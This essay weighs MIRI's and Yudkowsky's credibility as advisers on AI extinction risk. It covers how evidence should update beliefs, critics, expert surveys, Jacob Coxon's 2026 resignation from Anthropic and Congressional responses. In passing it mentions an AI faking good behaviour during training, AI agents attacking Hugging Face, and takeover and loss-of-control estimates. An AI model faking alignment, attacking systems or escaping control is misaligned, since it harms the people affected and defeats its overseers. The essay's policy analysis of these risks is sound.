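In the essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the founders of Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI agents, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares present almost no empirical evidence. Mechanize would lose business if AI development were halted, but the complaint still deserves an answer. Some readers replied that certain dangers will appear only in AIs more capable than today's, so any early warning has to rely partly on logic. If a person can work out how an AI might fake good behaviour during training, a much cleverer AI could presumably work it out too.

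That is a fair defence of arguing from logic, but it doesn't settle what should count as evidence. Yudkowsky's own 2007 essay "Conservation of Expected Evidence" gives a good rule. If seeing something would make you more confident in a theory, then failing to see it must make you less confident. His example was Earl Warren, who as attorney general of California in 1942 treated the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans as an ominous sign.

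The rule applies to the break-ins of summer 2026. Suppose Yudkowsky's theory gave a 90 per cent chance of such incidents by now and a more hopeful theory gave 60 per cent. The break-ins would multiply the odds in favour of his theory by 1.5 (90/60). If there had been none, the odds would have fallen to a quarter of what they were (10/40). Anyone who counts the break-ins as support for his theory has to accept that several years without such incidents would count against it, even if they expect a dangerous AI to wait before acting. MIRI could answer much of the criticism by saying in advance which results would change its mind, and by how much.

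### Does MIRI say that doom is inevitable?

Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and is a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on social media in September 2025. He thanked them for bringing AI safety to a wide audience, but said they were wrong that doom is inevitable and that presenting it that way was unhelpful. He cited 2022 estimates by superforecasters and AI researchers that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.4 to 3 per cent. He also argued that treating doom as certain ignores the good AI could do and draws attention away from dangers such as authoritarian rule.

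Robinson's objection is wrong as worded. The book says repeatedly that people can still prevent the catastrophe by not building superintelligence, and Soares has said the same since. Robinson may have meant that the outcome would be uncertain even if somebody built it. Yudkowsky and Soares do reject that claim, and Christiano and Shlegeris have argued for it in much more detail. Robinson's point about benefits is weaker, because a halt would delay them but not necessarily give them up for good.

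Robinson accepts that most people wouldn't risk even a 0.3 per cent chance of losing everyone they love. Even his lower estimate of 0.4 per cent comes to 32 million expected deaths. A legislator can therefore conclude that the warnings are worth acting on without deciding whose estimate is better, Robinson's or Yudkowsky's, but she needs a view on the number before choosing something as drastic as a halt.

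Robinson also mentioned a study that found no correlation between how accurate people's near-term forecasts were and what they predicted for the distant future. If that holds up, scoring old predictions is a poor way to choose between Yudkowsky and his critics on extinction. It would also weaken the case for quoting superforecasters on this question, since they earned that title by answering short-term questions.

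Some sympathetic readers want MIRI to report the whole range of expert opinion, because MIRI is easy to dismiss when it claims near-certainty. One MIRI employee, giving a personal view, replied that MIRI speaks only for itself, and that its leaders would be dishonest if they professed doubts they don't have. That is a good reply from someone raising an alarm, but a technical adviser to a government also has a duty to explain how many other experts disagree and why.

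### Experience, mandate and background

Yudkowsky has never worked in government, and MIRI came to policy late, but its draft treaty is careful and more detailed than most rival proposals. MIRI is less careful when it talks to journalists. The Los Angeles Times column *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026), about the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, reports that Rob Bensinger of MIRI said people overcomplicate regulation, and that controlling resources such as water, power and data centres would be enough to gain leverage. His colleagues' treaty would require much more. Diplomats and lawyers should treat MIRI's drafts as proposals to test, since they know better than MIRI which parts other governments would refuse.

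Yudkowsky is unelected, like other advisers, and this does no harm as long as elected politicians make the decisions. It matters more when somebody speaks for a movement. Only a minority of the leaders surveyed before the 2026 summit came close to Yudkowsky's pessimism, so he can speak for one faction at most. His critics face the same problem. When Robinson posted his review on LinkedIn as an "Effective Altruism Take", a reader objected that people might think he was speaking for all effective altruists.

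A different objection is that the movement's leading voices come from too small a set of communities. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of artificial intelligence safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the movement's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping communities, shaped by effective altruism and longtermism, reinforce one another's beliefs through these activities, and that members then carry those beliefs into companies, universities and policy organisations.

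This makes agreement among members less informative, though it doesn't show that their beliefs are false. If the errors of *n* people have an average correlation of *r*, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For a hundred people and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three independent estimates. Hinton's and Bengio's views are valuable evidence partly because they became concerned in a different way, after decades of building the technology.

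### Who else could advise governments?

Executives at AI companies know things about their models that no outsider does, so governments need their evidence. They also have far more money at stake than anyone at MIRI. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public at a projected valuation of $2 trillion, according to The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* The article suggests that even warnings of extinction serve the companies, because they excite investors. Mowshowitz disagrees in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, pointing out that the companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction and that the most worried employees feel they have to resign before speaking out.

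Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, at least about employees. But the money at stake is a good reason not to let executives design the rules, since they would prefer ones that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Their access to information is also limited. At a hearing in New York in October 2026, the speaker of the city council asked companies to put a number on the worst risk. Morgan Dwyer, an OpenAI policy chief, said she didn't know the number and that it didn't matter whether it was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because none of these was "remotely acceptable" (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). Legislators would learn more by asking such companies for incident logs and test results.

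Hinton and Bengio both know far more about neural networks than Yudkowsky does, and Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. Garfinkel's reasoning also counts in their favour, because by changing their minds late they have shown that they can. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which about a hundred experts set out the evidence and their disagreements, as a technical adviser should. But Hinton's forecasts deserve the same scrutiny as Yudkowsky's. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals that took his advice would now be short of radiologists. He is at least frank about the uncertainty of extinction risk, and told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate it.

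Civil servants who test models for a government have technical knowledge and no shares to protect. Christiano led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. His lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, but that shutting AI down is harder than it sounds.

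Christiano has long criticized Yudkowsky and has worked in research and government, so his growing alarm is better evidence than another warning from MIRI would be. He also has a conflict of interest because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks only for himself. American agencies are weak. JB Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen complains in Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* that none of them can investigate a serious AI incident.

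The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security experts in the United States between April and July 2026, including retired generals and former members of the National Security Council. Most expected systems like AGI within a few years. More than half thought the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI was already at or above the level they would accept, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). The survey closed just before the attack on Hugging Face became public, so the attack can't explain their concern.

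The security experts know how to verify treaties and what rival states might do, but they aren't necessarily experts on AI or biology. Seventy per cent of them said AI already makes it meaningfully easier to develop biological weapons. This surprised Melissa Hopkins of Johns Hopkins University, who finds less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory. The difference may be because the security experts know about threats that biologists don't, or because the biologists know how hard the laboratory work is.

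Only elected politicians have a mandate to decide, but they have conflicts of interest too. The New Republic cites a report that political funds aligned with the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent $127 million on more than 100 primary elections in 2026, and that their side won about 90 per cent of them. The money didn't necessarily decide those races, because donors like to back likely winners. But a politician who has seen such spending in a neighbouring district may hesitate to vote for a ban.

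### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, nearly all of it at OpenAI, which he had left that July. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030, describing his colleagues' opinions as well as his own.

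Two of those colleagues supported him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising more capable AIs, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that senior staff tend to worry more. Both comments appear in International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. The Los Angeles Times column quotes Hubinger but a few paragraphs later mistakenly attributes his 10 per cent figure to Coxon.

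The thread had more than 150 million views within days, although one person can account for many views. Yudkowsky, who had said much the same for two decades, proposed calling the date Coxon Day. An adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* explained the reaction by saying that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. But Congress had already heard from Bengio, Stuart Russell and Amodei, who testified to a Senate committee in July 2023, as ChinaTechNews' *AI leaders warn Senate of twin risks* (2023) records. Coxon had given up a job to deliver his warning, two months after AI agents had attacked a real company, and that probably mattered more than anything new in what he said.

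Coxon is an excellent witness to what people inside the companies believe and how they behave, but he has no special authority on the probability of extinction, which he didn't work on. He told the New York hearing that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. Legislators should treat that as an informed opinion and weigh it against others.

### Contact and influence

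Politicians now often meet people from the movement, but a meeting, an invitation or a quotation doesn't show that the movement is shaping policy. Showing influence requires finding a decision that would have been different without the adviser. Good signs are that the decision came after the contact, that it resembles what the adviser asked for, that the politician credits the adviser, and that nothing else explains it as well.

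Yudkowsky and Soares met with Bernie Sanders in February 2026, but a meeting alone doesn't show influence. Gambino's *‘Slow this thing down’* reports that Sanders also met with a series of industry leaders in California. He later spent an hour in private with Sam Altman discussing public ownership of AI, according to Cappelletti and Kim's *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting about the public ownership* (2026). He presumably didn't adopt all the opinions of the people he met.

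Sanders chose experts with more conventional credentials to appear beside him. His April panel at the Capitol consisted of Max Tegmark, the Montreal researcher David Krueger and two Chinese academics, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). For a briefing on 16 September, he announced Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a safety researcher who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* lists nobody from MIRI. In November he cited Hinton again, while Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari cited the companies' own engineers, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

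The best evidence that MIRI has influenced a decision is Mowshowitz's statement that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* itself convinced Congressman Greg Casar of the danger. On 3 September, Casar and Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Coxon's resignation can't have prompted the bill, because it came five days after the announcement, but the July attack on Hugging Face may have.

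The bill shares MIRI's aim but differs in design. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, the bill's pause would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling in MIRI's treaty. So MIRI probably helped to persuade one member of Congress to sponsor a ban, and other people worked out the details. The reader who predicted in 2024 that MIRI would gain little political influence seems to have expected less than this. But sponsoring a bill is much easier than passing one, and this one was still in committee in November.

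Coxon's effect on the political calendar is easier to see. The day after he resigned, one member of Congress proposed a special session on AI and another called for a new regulatory agency. On 30 September Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50 per cent chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). Coxon testified in New York at the request of the city council's speaker, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), while the council was considering whistleblower protections and a city-run "kill switch".

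Alex Turner, the alignment researcher who had earlier opposed a pause, also testified in New York. He had left Google DeepMind by then, and he warned that companies were racing to build "our own adversary". Like Christiano, he had moved towards Yudkowsky's view of the danger after years of disagreeing with him. A legislator can reasonably give that change of mind more weight than Yudkowsky's consistency.

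Coxon also helped MIRI gain access to lawmakers. Mowshowitz quotes an Intelligencer article in which Soares describes arriving in Washington to meet one representative and ending up meeting about six, who kept coming into the room with questions such as "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" Soares was good at raising an alarm, but they were asking him for a forecast and a policy. Nobody has a reliable answer to the first question, and answering the second requires people who know how to draft and enforce laws as well as people who understand AI.

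Congress had passed no law in response by the end of November. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks some measures could win that many votes, such as making companies protect their model weights from Chinese spies and protecting employees who speak out. People who are far less worried than Yudkowsky already support both.
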